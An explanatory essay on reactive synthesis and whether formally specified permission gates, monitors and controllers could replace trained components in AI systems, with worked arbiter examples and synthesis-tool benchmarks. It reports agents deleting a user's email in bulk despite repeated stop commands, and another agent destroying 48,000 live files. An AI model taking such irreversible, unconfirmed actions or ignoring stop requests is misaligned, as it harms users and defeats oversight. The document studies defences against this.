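# Could correct-by-construction synthesis replace training for safety-critical AI components?

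## What it would mean to replace training with synthesis

In synthesis, an engineer specifies in a formal language what a component must and must not do, and an algorithm automatically builds a program or circuit that meets the specification. Such a component is usually called correct by construction. *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal in which design tools generate error-free software from unambiguous requirements, and testing afterwards only validates the process. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples or define a reward, and an optimization procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well. The developers then find out how correct the network is by testing it.

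AI products contain small parts that constrain the rest of the system, and some of these have requirements that can be written in one line. The question is whether those parts could be synthesized instead of trained. It does not extend to whole language models, because nobody can write a specification for a helpful reply.

### Controllers, monitors and permission gates

A controller chooses a system's actions. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a neural network finds objects in the camera image, and a controller uses their positions and speeds to decide when to brake.

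A monitor watches a run and reports violations. For example, a company might monitor its coding assistant's command log and raise an alarm whenever the assistant reads a password file and then opens a network connection. The research system *VIGIL* (2026) monitors AI agents, which are language models that act through external tools. It compares the observed run with a behavioural specification, so it can catch violations that depend on the order of events rather than on any single event.

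A permission gate, which most users know as a dialog box, allows or blocks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Claude and Codex left the decision to the user by default, though both also seemed to use a language model as an automatic reviewer. Of the 21 research systems it surveyed, twelve enforced their rules deterministically, through ordinary code or the user's answer. None came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

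### Writing the requirement down

An agent that tidies a disk might be allowed to delete files only after the user confirms. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw nearly this rule for her email. It was to suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting mail in bulk. Yue told it several times from her phone to stop, then ran to the computer. The rule had existed only as text in the model's input, and Yue's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, was that it disappeared when the size of the inbox triggered compaction, a shortening of the agent's conversation history.

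As a specification for a gate, the rule reads, for each file:

*always (delete → confirmed)*

Here *delete* is true whenever the gate lets a deletion of that file through, and *confirmed* is true from the moment the user agrees. The notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events using operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". The compaction would not have affected a gate that kept the record of confirmations outside the conversation.

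This is a safety property: something bad never happens. The useful companion requirement, that the agent really does delete what the user has told it to delete, is a liveness property:

*always (confirmed → eventually delete)*

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the difference precisely. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A set P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution in P. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in P. An unconfirmed deletion therefore breaks the safety rule at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If the user confirmed an hour ago and the file is still there, the liveness rule has not been broken, because the deletion may still happen. A monitor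 can therefore report an unconfirmed deletion, but it can't report that "eventually" has failed, however long it waits.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A designer who specifies only the safety part may get a system that never does its job. For example, a gate that blocks every deletion satisfies *always (delete → confirmed)*. Engineers often replace "eventually" with a deadline. "Within ten seconds of confirmation" is a safety property because a violation can be observed once the ten seconds have passed. The lecture slides of Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, list timed responses of this kind among typical safety specifications.

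The gate cannot meet the liveness requirement alone, with or without a deadline, because it can only allow or block what the agent proposes, and the agent may never propose the deletion. The requirement is therefore not realizable, meaning that no gate satisfies it against every behaviour of the environment (here the agent, the user and the operating system). The remedy is to add an environment assumption, a condition on the outside world under which the guarantee holds, such as that the agent eventually proposes every deletion the user has confirmed. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that such an assumption restrict the environment as little as possible and leave the component no trivial way to make it false.

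The synthesis task then takes the form *assumptions → guarantees*. A system satisfies this formula whenever an assumption is false, even if the system itself made it false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the club's owners a win provided that no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last minutes. They also describe a flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which may stop serving any plane once there are too many. Suppose the designer of the deletion gate assumed that fewer than 100 confirmations would ever be waiting at once, and the user selects a whole folder. The assumption is now false, so the gate satisfies its specification whatever it does next, including letting through deletions nobody confirmed. Bloem and colleagues review several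 repairs and find shortcomings in each.

The assumptions rest on a world model, a mathematical description of how the component's surroundings respond to its outputs. For the gate, this model would include the claim that deleting a folder removes the files in that folder and no others.

### Four ways to obtain the component

The ordinary route is to train a component and then test it. The developer collects proposed commands with the conversations around them, labels each deletion as confirmed or not, trains a classifier and measures its errors on held-out examples. This gives only an estimate of the failure rate. If 3,000 independent test cases pass without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that real cases come from the same distribution as the tests. The developer has to trust that assumption, and Yue's two inboxes show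 how easily it fails. Theory offers error bounds for learned components too, but *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that they mostly concern "somewhat unrealistic settings" in which the examples are independent draws from one distribution. An attacker who searches for the remaining failures does not choose cases at random. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) rejects trained classifiers and prompts for security-critical enforcement because they carry no formal guarantee.

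A developer can also train the component and then verify it. A verifier takes a model of the finished component, a model of its environment and the property, and either proves that the property holds or produces a counterexample, a run in which it fails. A proof covers every input in the model, including those no tester thought of. The user of the component must still trust the verifier and trust that the two models match the running network and its actual environment. It is often hard to get either result, and Könighofer's slides list "inconclusive" as the outcome when the learned system is too complicated. Retraining also voids the proof, because it changes the component.

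In generate-and-check synthesis, the program that searches for a design does not need to be trusted. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a reasoning model writes a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. A model checker, which covers all of the circuit's possible runs, either proves that the circuit meets its temporal specification or returns a counterexample, which the reasoning model uses to repair the circuit. The reasoning model is not part of the finished circuit, whereas train-then-verify deploys the trained network itself. The reasoning model is not guaranteed to produce a circuit that passes, and relying on one that does still requires trusting the checker, the specification and its assumptions.

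The same division of labour works for individual actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach to every tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock independently works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. For the deletion rule, the proof would be little more than a pointer to the recorded confirmation. The guarantee holds even if the agent is careless, hijacked or hostile, but it depends on a small proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does being correct.

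Direct synthesis needs no proposer. The algorithm treats the specification as a game between the component and its environment, computes the states from which the component can keep the rule whatever the environment does, and derives the component's moves from that set. For the deletion rule, the resulting component stores one bit per file, which the user's confirmation switches on, and blocks deletion while the bit is off. If a complete algorithm finishes, it either returns a component that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists, but for richer specifications the computation can be prohibitively large. One has to trust the synthesis tool as well as the specification and its assumptions. A cautious engineer would still run a model checker on the output, and then the tool needs no more trust than the reasoning model in generate and check.

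All of these methods except plain training produce a proof about a mathematical object. The compiler and hardware that turn that object into a running component are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

### Correct by construction as a goal for AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes five challenges in building AI systems with provable correctness, the last of which is correct-by-construction design. The paper takes two models for this from conventional engineering. One interleaves verification with the steps that compile a design, as chip designers do. The other changes the synthesis algorithm so that its output satisfies the specification. The paper's example of the second is reactive synthesis, which takes a temporal specification and automatically constructs a system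 that responds to inputs indefinitely.

For AI they had a broader goal. They wanted learned components that also satisfy a formal specification, and a method for designing whole systems from learned and conventional parts. A learner would produce these components by querying an oracle, which would often answer with counterexamples. A trained network that provably met its specification would have counted as a success, so they did not treat synthesis as opposed to training. They called the goal "perhaps the toughest challenge of all" and doubted that it was reachable in many settings, including autonomous driving, because verification there is mostly undecidable and the environment is hard to model. For those settings they recommended adding run-time checks, with a simple verified module ready to take over from a complex one.

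Their treatment of specifications is the best argument for asking about components. They could not say how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, so they proposed specifying instead that the car keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. That specification doesn't mention a learned component, although one may well measure the distance. The same approach can be applied to a language-model agent. "Gives good advice" has no formal counterpart, but "deletes nothing without confirmation" concerns only the actions the model outputs, and a small gate can check those. Ciliberto and colleagues make this point about their own system, which never looks inside the agent. However, a gate guarantees nothing about how well the agent does its work. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" go further and seek proofs about the effects of whole AI systems.

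### Three questions for any component

Synthesis needs the requirement in a formal language, which may be hard to write. The deletion rule, for example, needs definitions of both "delete" and "confirmed". Overwriting a file with nothing destroys its contents without any delete command. If the user types "fine, go ahead" after a list of forty files, some program has to decide what "confirmed" now covers, and if that program is a language model, the specification depends on a trained component. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the available predicates and observations determine which requirements a rule can express. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and holds that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend so much on context that formal policy languages cannot capture them.

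To replace training, a synthesis method must find a design that satisfies the specification within acceptable time and expense. There may be no such design, or none that an algorithm can find in reasonable time. Paying people to write specifications and proofs adds to the expense. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is now removing this labor expense, which has long kept formal methods out of ordinary software.

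A synthesized component's guarantee holds in its world model, and it can fail in the real system if the model leaves out something relevant. In September 2026 a coding agent that was rebuilding a test environment deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. If a synthesized gate had checked the agent's commands, and the developer had confirmed the removal of the test folder, a gate with no junctions in its world model would have let the command through. Every step would have satisfied *always (delete → confirmed)* in the model, but the live files would still have been deleted.

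## A bus arbiter generated from its specification, and what the method costs

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several clients may use a shared bus, the wires that parts of a chip use to exchange data. If two clients drive the bus at the same time, they corrupt each other's data. Arbiters suit synthesis better than gates on a file system do, because an arbiter's surroundings are other circuits on the same chip. Those circuits follow a published protocol and run in step with a clock, so the world model is unlikely to leave out something like the junctions.

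### Two clients and one bus

At every clock tick, client 1 sets the signal r1 if it wants the bus, and client 2 sets r2. The arbiter reads both signals and, in the same tick, sets g1 or g2 to grant the bus. The specification has three lines:

*always not (g1 and g2)*

*always (r1 → eventually g1)*

*always (r2 → eventually g2)*

Reactive synthesis treats the specification as a game between the arbiter and its environment, the two clients. In each round the clients pick r1 and r2, and then the arbiter picks g1 and g2. The arbiter wins if the infinite sequence of moves satisfies all three lines of the specification. A strategy is a rule that determines the arbiter's move after every possible history. The specification is realizable if the arbiter has a strategy that wins whatever the clients do.

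The arbiter only has to track which clients are waiting. Let w1 be true at the end of a round if client 1 has asked for the bus and has had no grant since, and define w2 in the same way for client 2. This gives four positions: neither client waits, only client 1 waits, only client 2 waits, or both wait. The two "eventually" lines hold exactly when play keeps returning to positions where w1 is false and to positions where w2 is false. A grant to client 1 makes w1 false whatever the clients did in that round, and a grant to client 2 does the same for w2. The arbiter can therefore reach either goal from any position in one round, and it wins by pursuing them in turn. The simplest such strategy grants the bus to client 1 in odd rounds and to client 2 in even rounds, so no client waits longer than one round.

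As a circuit, this strategy is a single memory bit that flips at every tick. It ignores r1 and r2, so it wastes half of the bus's time when only one client is busy. The designer may not have wanted that, but the three lines allow it.

Suppose the designer forbids grants without a request by adding *always (g1 → r1)* and *always (g2 → r2)*. The clients can then force the arbiter to violate its specification. Both send a request in the first round, the arbiter grants one, and the other client never requests again. The specification still requires a grant for that client, but the new rules forbid it. The designer has to decide what the arbiter must do when a client stops requesting, which the original specification left open.

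### Grants in the same tick

Waiting may be unacceptable, so the designer might require each grant to come in the same tick as its request:

*always (r1 → g1)*

*always (r2 → g2)*

The rule against double grants stays, and the clients now win in the first round by both asking. The arbiter has four possible answers. Granting neither client breaks both new rules, granting only one breaks the rule for the other, and granting both breaks the rule against double grants. The specification is therefore unrealizable, and a synthesis tool can return the clients' winning strategy to show why. A developer who trained an arbiter for the same requirement would see only a failure rate that never reached zero, and would not know whether more training could help.

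Adding the environment assumption *always not (r1 and r2)* makes the specification realizable. Two wires are then enough to satisfy it, one connecting r1 to g1 and the other r2 to g2. This circuit keeps the bus safe only if the clients never request it at the same time. If they do, the circuit grants both requests and the clients corrupt the data, yet the circuit still satisfies its specification because the assumption was false.

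A slightly different circuit, in which g2 is true only if r2 is true and r1 is false, satisfies the same specification and never grants both. The algorithm has no reason to prefer it, and a tool that minimizes the number of gates would choose the wires. The designer can exclude the wires by taking the rule against double grants out of the implication, so that only the speed of the grants depends on the assumption:

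*always not (g1 and g2)*, and *(always not (r1 and r2)) → (always (r1 → g1) and always (r2 → g2))*

If the clients now break the assumption, one of them misses its grant, but the data survives.

### From formula to circuit

With two clients, a person can see that the arbiter should track who is waiting, but a tool has to derive this from the formula. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*.

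The tool first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the record of requests and grants tick by tick and accepts exactly the records that satisfy the formula. The easiest automaton to build is nondeterministic, meaning it can guess. For a requirement such as "client 1 eventually stops asking for good", it can guess at some tick that client 1 has just made its last request. An arbiter cannot act on a guess about the future, so the tool needs a deterministic automaton, whose state depends only on what has already happened. Building the nondeterministic automaton can take time exponential in the length of the formula, and building the deterministic one can take doubly exponential time.

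The deterministic automaton is usually a parity automaton. Each state has a number, and the automaton accepts a run if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. For the two-client arbiter, the state entered each time both goals have been reached in turn is numbered 0. Every other state is numbered 1, including a dead end entered if the arbiter grants both clients access at once. The automaton therefore accepts a run only if the arbiter keeps serving both clients and never grants both at once.

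Next, the tool turns the automaton into a game by splitting every transition into a move by the environment (the requests) and a move by the arbiter (the grants). It computes the states from which the arbiter can force acceptance. If the starting state is not among them, the specification is unrealizable. Otherwise the tool extracts a winning strategy as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and input. To build the circuit, it numbers the states in binary, stores the current state's number in memory bits, and works out the gates for each output and each memory bit. The alternating arbiter needs only one memory bit because it has two states.

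### Church's problem and the doubly exponential worst case

In 1957, Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a logical requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs and either finds a circuit that meets it or shows that none exists. Büchi and Landweber solved this problem in 1969 using infinite games. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), these early solutions started from a logic called S1S, for which the complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the computation required.

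Linear temporal logic, which Pnueli proposed in 1977, reduced the computation that synthesis requires. Two early attempts to synthesize programs from temporal formulas checked only whether a formula was satisfiable, meaning that some run makes it true. This was a mistake, as the same-tick arbiter shows. Its specification holds in runs where the clients never ask together, but no arbiter can guarantee it for every pattern of requests. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner treated the environment as an adversary and gave an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time. They also showed that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

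Both exponentials arise, for example, in a component that checks whether a door code has appeared before. It reads a stream of n-bit codes, then receives one more as a query. The formula compares codes bit by bit, so its length grows only with about the square of n. But the component has to store which codes have appeared. There are 2^n possible codes and therefore 2^(2^n) possible sets of codes, each of which needs its own state.

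| Bits per code | Possible codes | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

An algorithm that lists the states one by one fails by the last row. But a circuit for that row needs only about 64 bits of memory, one for each code, and an engineer could draw it in an afternoon. The number of states can be a poor measure of how difficult a component is. Much of the progress since 1989 has come from algorithms that handle large sets of states at once.

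The worst case is also a poor guide to the formulas that engineers write. In the 2021 edition of SYNTCOMP, the field's annual competition, the median formula was 896 characters long and the longest 330,512, yet the winning tool solved 90% of the 942 problems, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Many specifications have a simple shape. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) count at least 262 "obligations" among the competition's 959 distinct specifications. An obligation combines safety properties with requirements that something happen at least once, and its deterministic automaton is much easier to build and shrink. The deletion rule for the gate is a pure safety property, so it belongs to this class.

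Even so, Bloem and colleagues write that the bound gave synthesis a reputation as hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it on a large system.

### Problems that no algorithm solves in general

The arbiter described so far sees every request. On a large chip, a designer might want two arbiters, each placed beside its own client and seeing only that client's signals. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that this distributed version is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every specification, whether suitable arbiters exist. Because neither arbiter sees the other's inputs, an adversary can choose those inputs so that the arbiters' outputs stay consistent only if both produce the steps of a computer program. A method for deciding whether suitable arbiters exist would then also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

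The problem becomes decidable again if the designer limits the size of each part, because only finitely many candidates remain. A tool can start with one state per part and raise the limit by one each time the search fails. It finds a solution if one exists, but may search forever if none does.

A designer might also want one design that works for any number of clients. This problem, called parameterized synthesis, is undecidable too. *Natural Synthesis* points out that checking a finished parameterized design is also undecidable, so even generate and check loses its full guarantee here. The usual remedy is to restrict the architecture. In a token ring, identical components pass a token around a circle, and a component may grant the bus only while it holds the token. This makes double grants impossible with any number of components, and for suitable requirements a component that works in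 a small ring also works in every larger one. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014) used such rings for an industrial bus in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*. They synthesized a component that serves a single client, and a designer can put any number of copies in the ring.

Neither result affects the deletion gate, because it is a single component that sees every proposed action and every confirmation. The results would matter for a company that spread its permission rules over many gates that each saw different information.

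### A cheaper fragment of the logic

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues obtained a lower cost by restricting what the designer may write. Their fragment is called GR(1), for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its core is a single implication:

*(always eventually p1) and … and (always eventually pm) → (always eventually q1) and … and (always eventually qn)*

Each p is a condition the environment must bring about again and again, and each q is one the component must bring about again and again in return. Both sides may also include conditions on the starting state and rules for single steps, such as the rule against double grants.

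The original two-client arbiter fits this form once the designer adds the variables w1 and w2. The line *always (r1 → eventually g1)* becomes *always eventually not w1*. Many other requirements can be rewritten the same way, by adding a variable that records the relevant part of the past. Since the designer supplies these small deterministic pieces, the tool can skip the computationally demanding construction of a deterministic automaton.

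To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all states as candidates. For each q, it finds the candidates from which the component can force the play to a state where q holds and remain among the candidates. It also keeps the states from which the component can continue forever while some p stays false, because the environment has then violated its assumptions. It removes all other states and repeats the process until there are none left to remove. If the starting state is still a candidate, the component wins by pursuing q1, then q2, and so on in a cycle, as the two-client arbiter did.

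With N states, the algorithm needs at most on the order of m × n × N² symbolic steps. One symbolic step takes a whole set of states and finds every state from which the component can force its way into that set in a single move. N doubles with every true-or-false variable, so this bound still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty variables give about a million states, and thirty give about a billion. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) also note in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* that the running time is polynomial in the size of the game graph, which is itself exponential in the number of variables.

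GR(1) cannot express some requirements. For example, "every client that asks infinitely often gets the bus infinitely often" needs a separate implication for each client, and GR(1) allows only one. GR(1) can express a weaker form of fairness, which requires *always eventually (not asking, or holding the bus)* for each client. This guarantees the bus to a client that keeps its request active, but not to one that drops its request from time to time.

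Someone still has to write the specification. Kouteili and colleagues tried to learn it instead, from logs of correct and incorrect behaviour. For each of 60 hardware benchmarks, their tool received 20 good and 20 bad traces, each six steps long, and found a realizable GR(1) formula that separated them. This makes synthesis possible where nobody has a specification, but, as with training, the result depends on generalizing from examples. Many formulas can separate the same forty traces, so a circuit that provably satisfies the learned formula may still behave incorrectly in situations the traces don't cover.

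### The AMBA arbiter

The best-known test of GR(1) synthesis is an arbiter for the AMBA Advanced High-performance Bus, a standard by the chip designer ARM that is common in embedded processors. Up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, start transfers, and up to 16 "slaves", such as memories, respond. A master can request a locked transfer, which the arbiter may not interrupt. The case study first appeared in 2007, and Bloem and colleagues give a later account of it in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*.

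Writing the specification was feasible. It has four assumptions about the masters and slaves and eleven guarantees by the arbiter, most of them one line long. One assumption is *always eventually HREADY*, where HREADY is the signal that a slave has finished with the current data. The AMBA standard forbids a slave to hold this signal low forever, so any slave that complies with the standard satisfies the assumption. One guarantee is the weak form of fairness just described. The standard doesn't require it, but without it an arbiter that never served most of the masters would have met the specification. The specification leaves out some optional features, such as a slave's right to split a long transfer and resume it later.

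Finding a design was harder. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve, and the standard allows up to sixteen. The tool spent only a small part of that time deciding whether the specification was realizable. It spent most of it constructing the strategy, particularly rearranging its binary decision diagrams. These are compressed graphs that represent large sets of states, and their size depends heavily on the order in which they test the variables. Ten masters took less time than nine, and the researchers could not explain why.

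The generated circuits were also large. With one master, the generated arbiter was about as big as a hand-written one. The hand-written design hardly grew as masters were added, but the generated one grew quickly, and at ten masters it was about a hundred times larger than the hand-written one. Both served the masters in rotation, the generated one because the synthesis algorithm works through its goals in a cycle.

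Much of the synthesis time and circuit size depended on how the specification was written. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, rewrote it with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. They included a signal that the earlier version had ignored, which shows whether a transfer is idle, starting or continuing. This made two helper variables unnecessary. In their measurements, synthesis time for ten masters fell from nearly five hours to under eleven minutes, and the circuit shrank from about 46,000 gates to about 3,000. Their circuit for all 16 masters used about 6,000 gates.

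This weakens one of the main selling points of synthesis, that the designer says what the component should do and the algorithm works out how. Godhal and colleagues ended up with a list of principles for writing specifications that synthesize well, so the designer still needs to know something about the algorithm. They also more than doubled the number of assumptions, and the arbiter's guarantee applies only if the masters and slaves meet all of them. A chip designer can check those circuits against the assumptions, but nobody can check the users and websites in an AI agent's environment that way.

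Better algorithms also helped. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) reports that reordering the decision diagrams while the tool constructs the strategy prevents the exponential blow-up seen in earlier work on the same arbiter. Other researchers tried to reduce circuit size directly. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* explain that the classic game algorithm has the best possible running time for a given length of specification, but may produce a larger implementation than necessary. Bounded synthesis looks for the smallest one. It fixes a number of states and builds a large formula over true-or-false variables that can be satisfied only if a correct machine of that size exists. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the method allows one more state and tries again. It becomes slow when even the smallest correct machine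 is big.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

SYNTCOMP has compared synthesis tools on a shared collection of problems since 2014. A model checker checks the circuits the tools produce, except for a handful that were too large to check in reasonable time. The organizers assumed those were correct. In the 2025 edition, each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per problem. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1297 of 1586 problems and SemML solved 1295, or about 82% each. Reasoning models paired with a model checker have since solved more of the same problems than either tool.

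The near-tie at the top is weak evidence of which tool is better. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), who develop SemML, explain in *SemML 2.0* that a new group of problems had triggered a crash in their tool that was trivial to fix. They then ran an improved version against its rivals on their own server, with 30 minutes per problem. SemML 2.0 produced circuits for 1375 of 1585 problems, against 1330 for Strix, which won the competition's LTL tracks until its developers stopped entering it in 2023, and 1213 for ltlsynt. Every tool solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds and no tool solved 128 of them, so the comparison depends on the other 530 or so.

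SemML's main advantage is that it rarely builds the whole automaton. A winning strategy often visits only a small part of it, so the tool builds a piece, checks whether that piece is enough to decide the game, and extends it if not. Trained models guide the choice of what to build next by predicting which moves are promising. A bad prediction wastes time, but it can't produce a wrong circuit, because the game solver must still verify that the strategy wins. SemML therefore uses machine learning during synthesis without putting any in the component or adding to the trusted computing base.

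These results have not brought the method into ordinary chip design. Jacobs and colleagues noted in 2024 that industry used model checking but had not adopted reactive synthesis or the academic tools for it. One likely reason is that synthesis requires a more complete specification. Engineers can model-check a few important properties of a finished design and leave the rest to testing, but to synthesize a design they have to specify everything that matters. Otherwise the algorithm can produce any design the specification permits, such as the arbiter that ignored its clients' requests.

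### Specifications with numbers

All the methods above assume finitely many states. Some components need numbers with no natural limit, such as the length of a queue or an agent's total spending. A designer can impose a limit and store the number in bits, but each extra bit doubles the number of states. Without a limit, the synthesis problem is undecidable.

Tools for such problems exist nonetheless. Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026) describe one called *sweap*. It replaces the numbers with a finite list of true-or-false facts, such as "x is greater than 0", and passes the simplified game to SemML or Strix. If the component wins the simplified game, its strategy also works with the actual numbers. If the environment wins, sweap checks whether the actual numbers could behave as the environment's strategy requires. If they could not, it adds the missing fact to the simplified game and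 tries again.

The hard part is liveness. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to bring a number y down to zero. The component can lower y by one only when a second number x is zero, and each time it does so, the environment resets x to an arbitrary value. The component should count x down to zero, lower y, and repeat. This process always ends, but the number of steps can't be known in advance. Knowing that x is greater than 0 isn't enough to prove that it ends, and neither is any finite list of similar facts, since x could start above every number in the list. The tool therefore adds a general rule from the start that a number that keeps falling and never rises must eventually drop below any given threshold.

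On problems from the research literature, sweap outperformed the main competing tool. Sweap may still run forever, and at first it did so even on some specifications that a person can see are unrealizable. In one such case, the component must keep x below 10 forever but must also, at some point, enter a state in which the environment may add any number to x. The environment wins by adding 10. Sweap failed to detect this because it required the environment to track the exact value of x beforehand, which takes infinitely many facts. Azzopardi and colleagues solved this by adding a mode in which the component tracks x instead, so the environment's winning move takes a single fact.

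## Reasoning models that write the design while a checker proves it

The competition's tools derive a circuit by solving a game. In *Natural Synthesis* (May 2026), a team at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany asked reasoning models to produce circuits from the same specifications. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

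### A circuit that waits for 27 clients

One of the problems is to design a circuit that detects when 27 clients have all finished. Each client signals on its own wire, and the circuit has a single output. The output may come on only if every client has signalled since the output was last on. If every client signals, the output must eventually come on.

The circuit printed in the paper takes fewer than 20 lines of Verilog. It stores one bit per client and switches that bit on when the client signals. Once all 27 clients have signalled, it turns the output on and clears the bits. The code would be just as short for 270 clients. Any correct detector has to remember which of the 27 clients have signalled so far. There are about 134 million combinations, and an algorithm that lists states one by one has to go through them all.

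The researchers prompt the model with the specification in the competition's format, after removing names and comments because these might give hints. The model has to determine whether the specification is realizable. If it is, the model writes the circuit. If it isn't, the model swaps the inputs and outputs and writes a circuit for the environment that defeats every possible component. For the arbiter that had to grant every request in the same tick, the environment's circuit would keep requesting the bus for both clients.

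Either answer goes to the checker. A program called Yosys translates the Verilog into gates, and the model checker nuXmv then tries to prove that the circuit meets its specification, with a limit of ten minutes. To make this easier, the researchers split the specification and check each guarantee separately. If a guarantee fails, nuXmv returns a run that violates it. For example, if the detector never cleared its bits, all clients could signal in the first tick and the output would still be on in the second, although nobody had signalled again. The reasoning model receives this run with an instruction to repair the circuit, and the new version goes back to the checker.

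### Results on the competition problems

The researchers tested two models at their highest reasoning settings on all 1586 problems of the 2025 competition, with at most two rounds of repair.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1392 | 1449 | 1467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1193 | 1311 | 1355 |

The best algorithmic tool, ltlsynt, had solved 1297 specifications. GPT-5.5 solved more on its first attempts, without feedback, including 640 realizable specifications and 752 unrealizable ones. Gemini overtook ltlsynt only after receiving a counterexample.

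These results depend almost entirely on reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved 123 problems with reasoning switched off, 911 with an average of about 1,000 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per problem, 1,287 with 3,450, and 1,392 with 6,900. The number of extra tokens needed for each additional problem solved rose steeply.

The models' advantage is largest on big problems. The researchers picked out 57 families of specifications. Within each family, the specifications differ only in a number, such as how many clients the detector has. At the largest size in the competition, ltlsynt and SemML each solved 19 of the 57, Gemini about 38 and GPT-5.5 about 41.

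GPT-5.5's overall lead shrinks from 170 problems to about 90 when it is compared with SemML 2.0, the improved tool described above, which solved 1375 problems on its developers' own server. The problem collection is also public, so the models' training data may include some of these specifications or circuits for them. The models could therefore do worse on unpublished specifications, though this doesn't make any of the circuits less correct. On the other hand, many problems were counted as unsolved because nuXmv ran out of time, and some of the circuits it was checking may be correct.

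### An earlier test with the opposite result

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier. They asked GPT-5 for one circuit for each of 433 competition problems labelled as realizable, at medium reasoning effort and without feedback. It got 229 right. With ten minutes per problem, ltlsynt produced 396 circuits, taking less than five seconds on average. The model checker confirmed 354 of these and ran out of time on the other 42. *Natural Synthesis* lists GPT-5's result as 229 of 1586, or 14%, but the correct figure is 229 of 433, or 53%.

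*Natural Synthesis* attributes the difference to including unrealizable specifications, asking for Verilog, supplying counterexamples and allowing more reasoning. The counterexamples can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.5 beat ltlsynt at the first attempt. The output format clearly matters, since GPT-5 solved 229 problems when it wrote in SMV, the model checker's input language, but only 150 when it had to list individual gates. The budget matters too. In 72 of the SMV cases GPT-5 used up its 16,384 tokens without producing a circuit, and in another 41 the checker ran out of time. GPT-5.5 is also newer than GPT-5, and neither paper separates the effect of the model from that of the set-up.

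GPT-5 did much better outside temporal logic. On small functions that had to follow a given grammar, it solved 143 of 148 problems, against 137 for the best symbolic tool. On missing conditions in distributed protocols, it solved 136 of 171, against 140, and on recursive functions both solved 41 of 42. In each of these areas, the model and the tool each solved some problems that the other missed, so Egolf and colleagues suggest running both in parallel. Since a checker examines every design, the user can take the first one that passes.

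The two methods can also work inside a single search. Egolf and colleagues found that Qwen, a smaller open model, often repeated itself, and only 165 of its 1,159 answers on the recursive functions were distinct. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, Egolf and Tripakis (2026) let a symbolic algorithm build the program piece by piece and use Qwen's word probabilities only to choose which piece to try next. The algorithm skips programs equivalent to earlier ones and drops a partial program once no completion can work. For example, a function that inserts an item into a list is wrong if it returns an empty list for an empty input, whatever the rest of the code does. This method solved 30 of 32 problems, while the search without a language model solved 22 and Qwen alone solved none. A theorem prover then proved 17 of the 30 programs correct automatically, and the researchers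 had to prove the other 13 by hand.

### Designs for any number of clients

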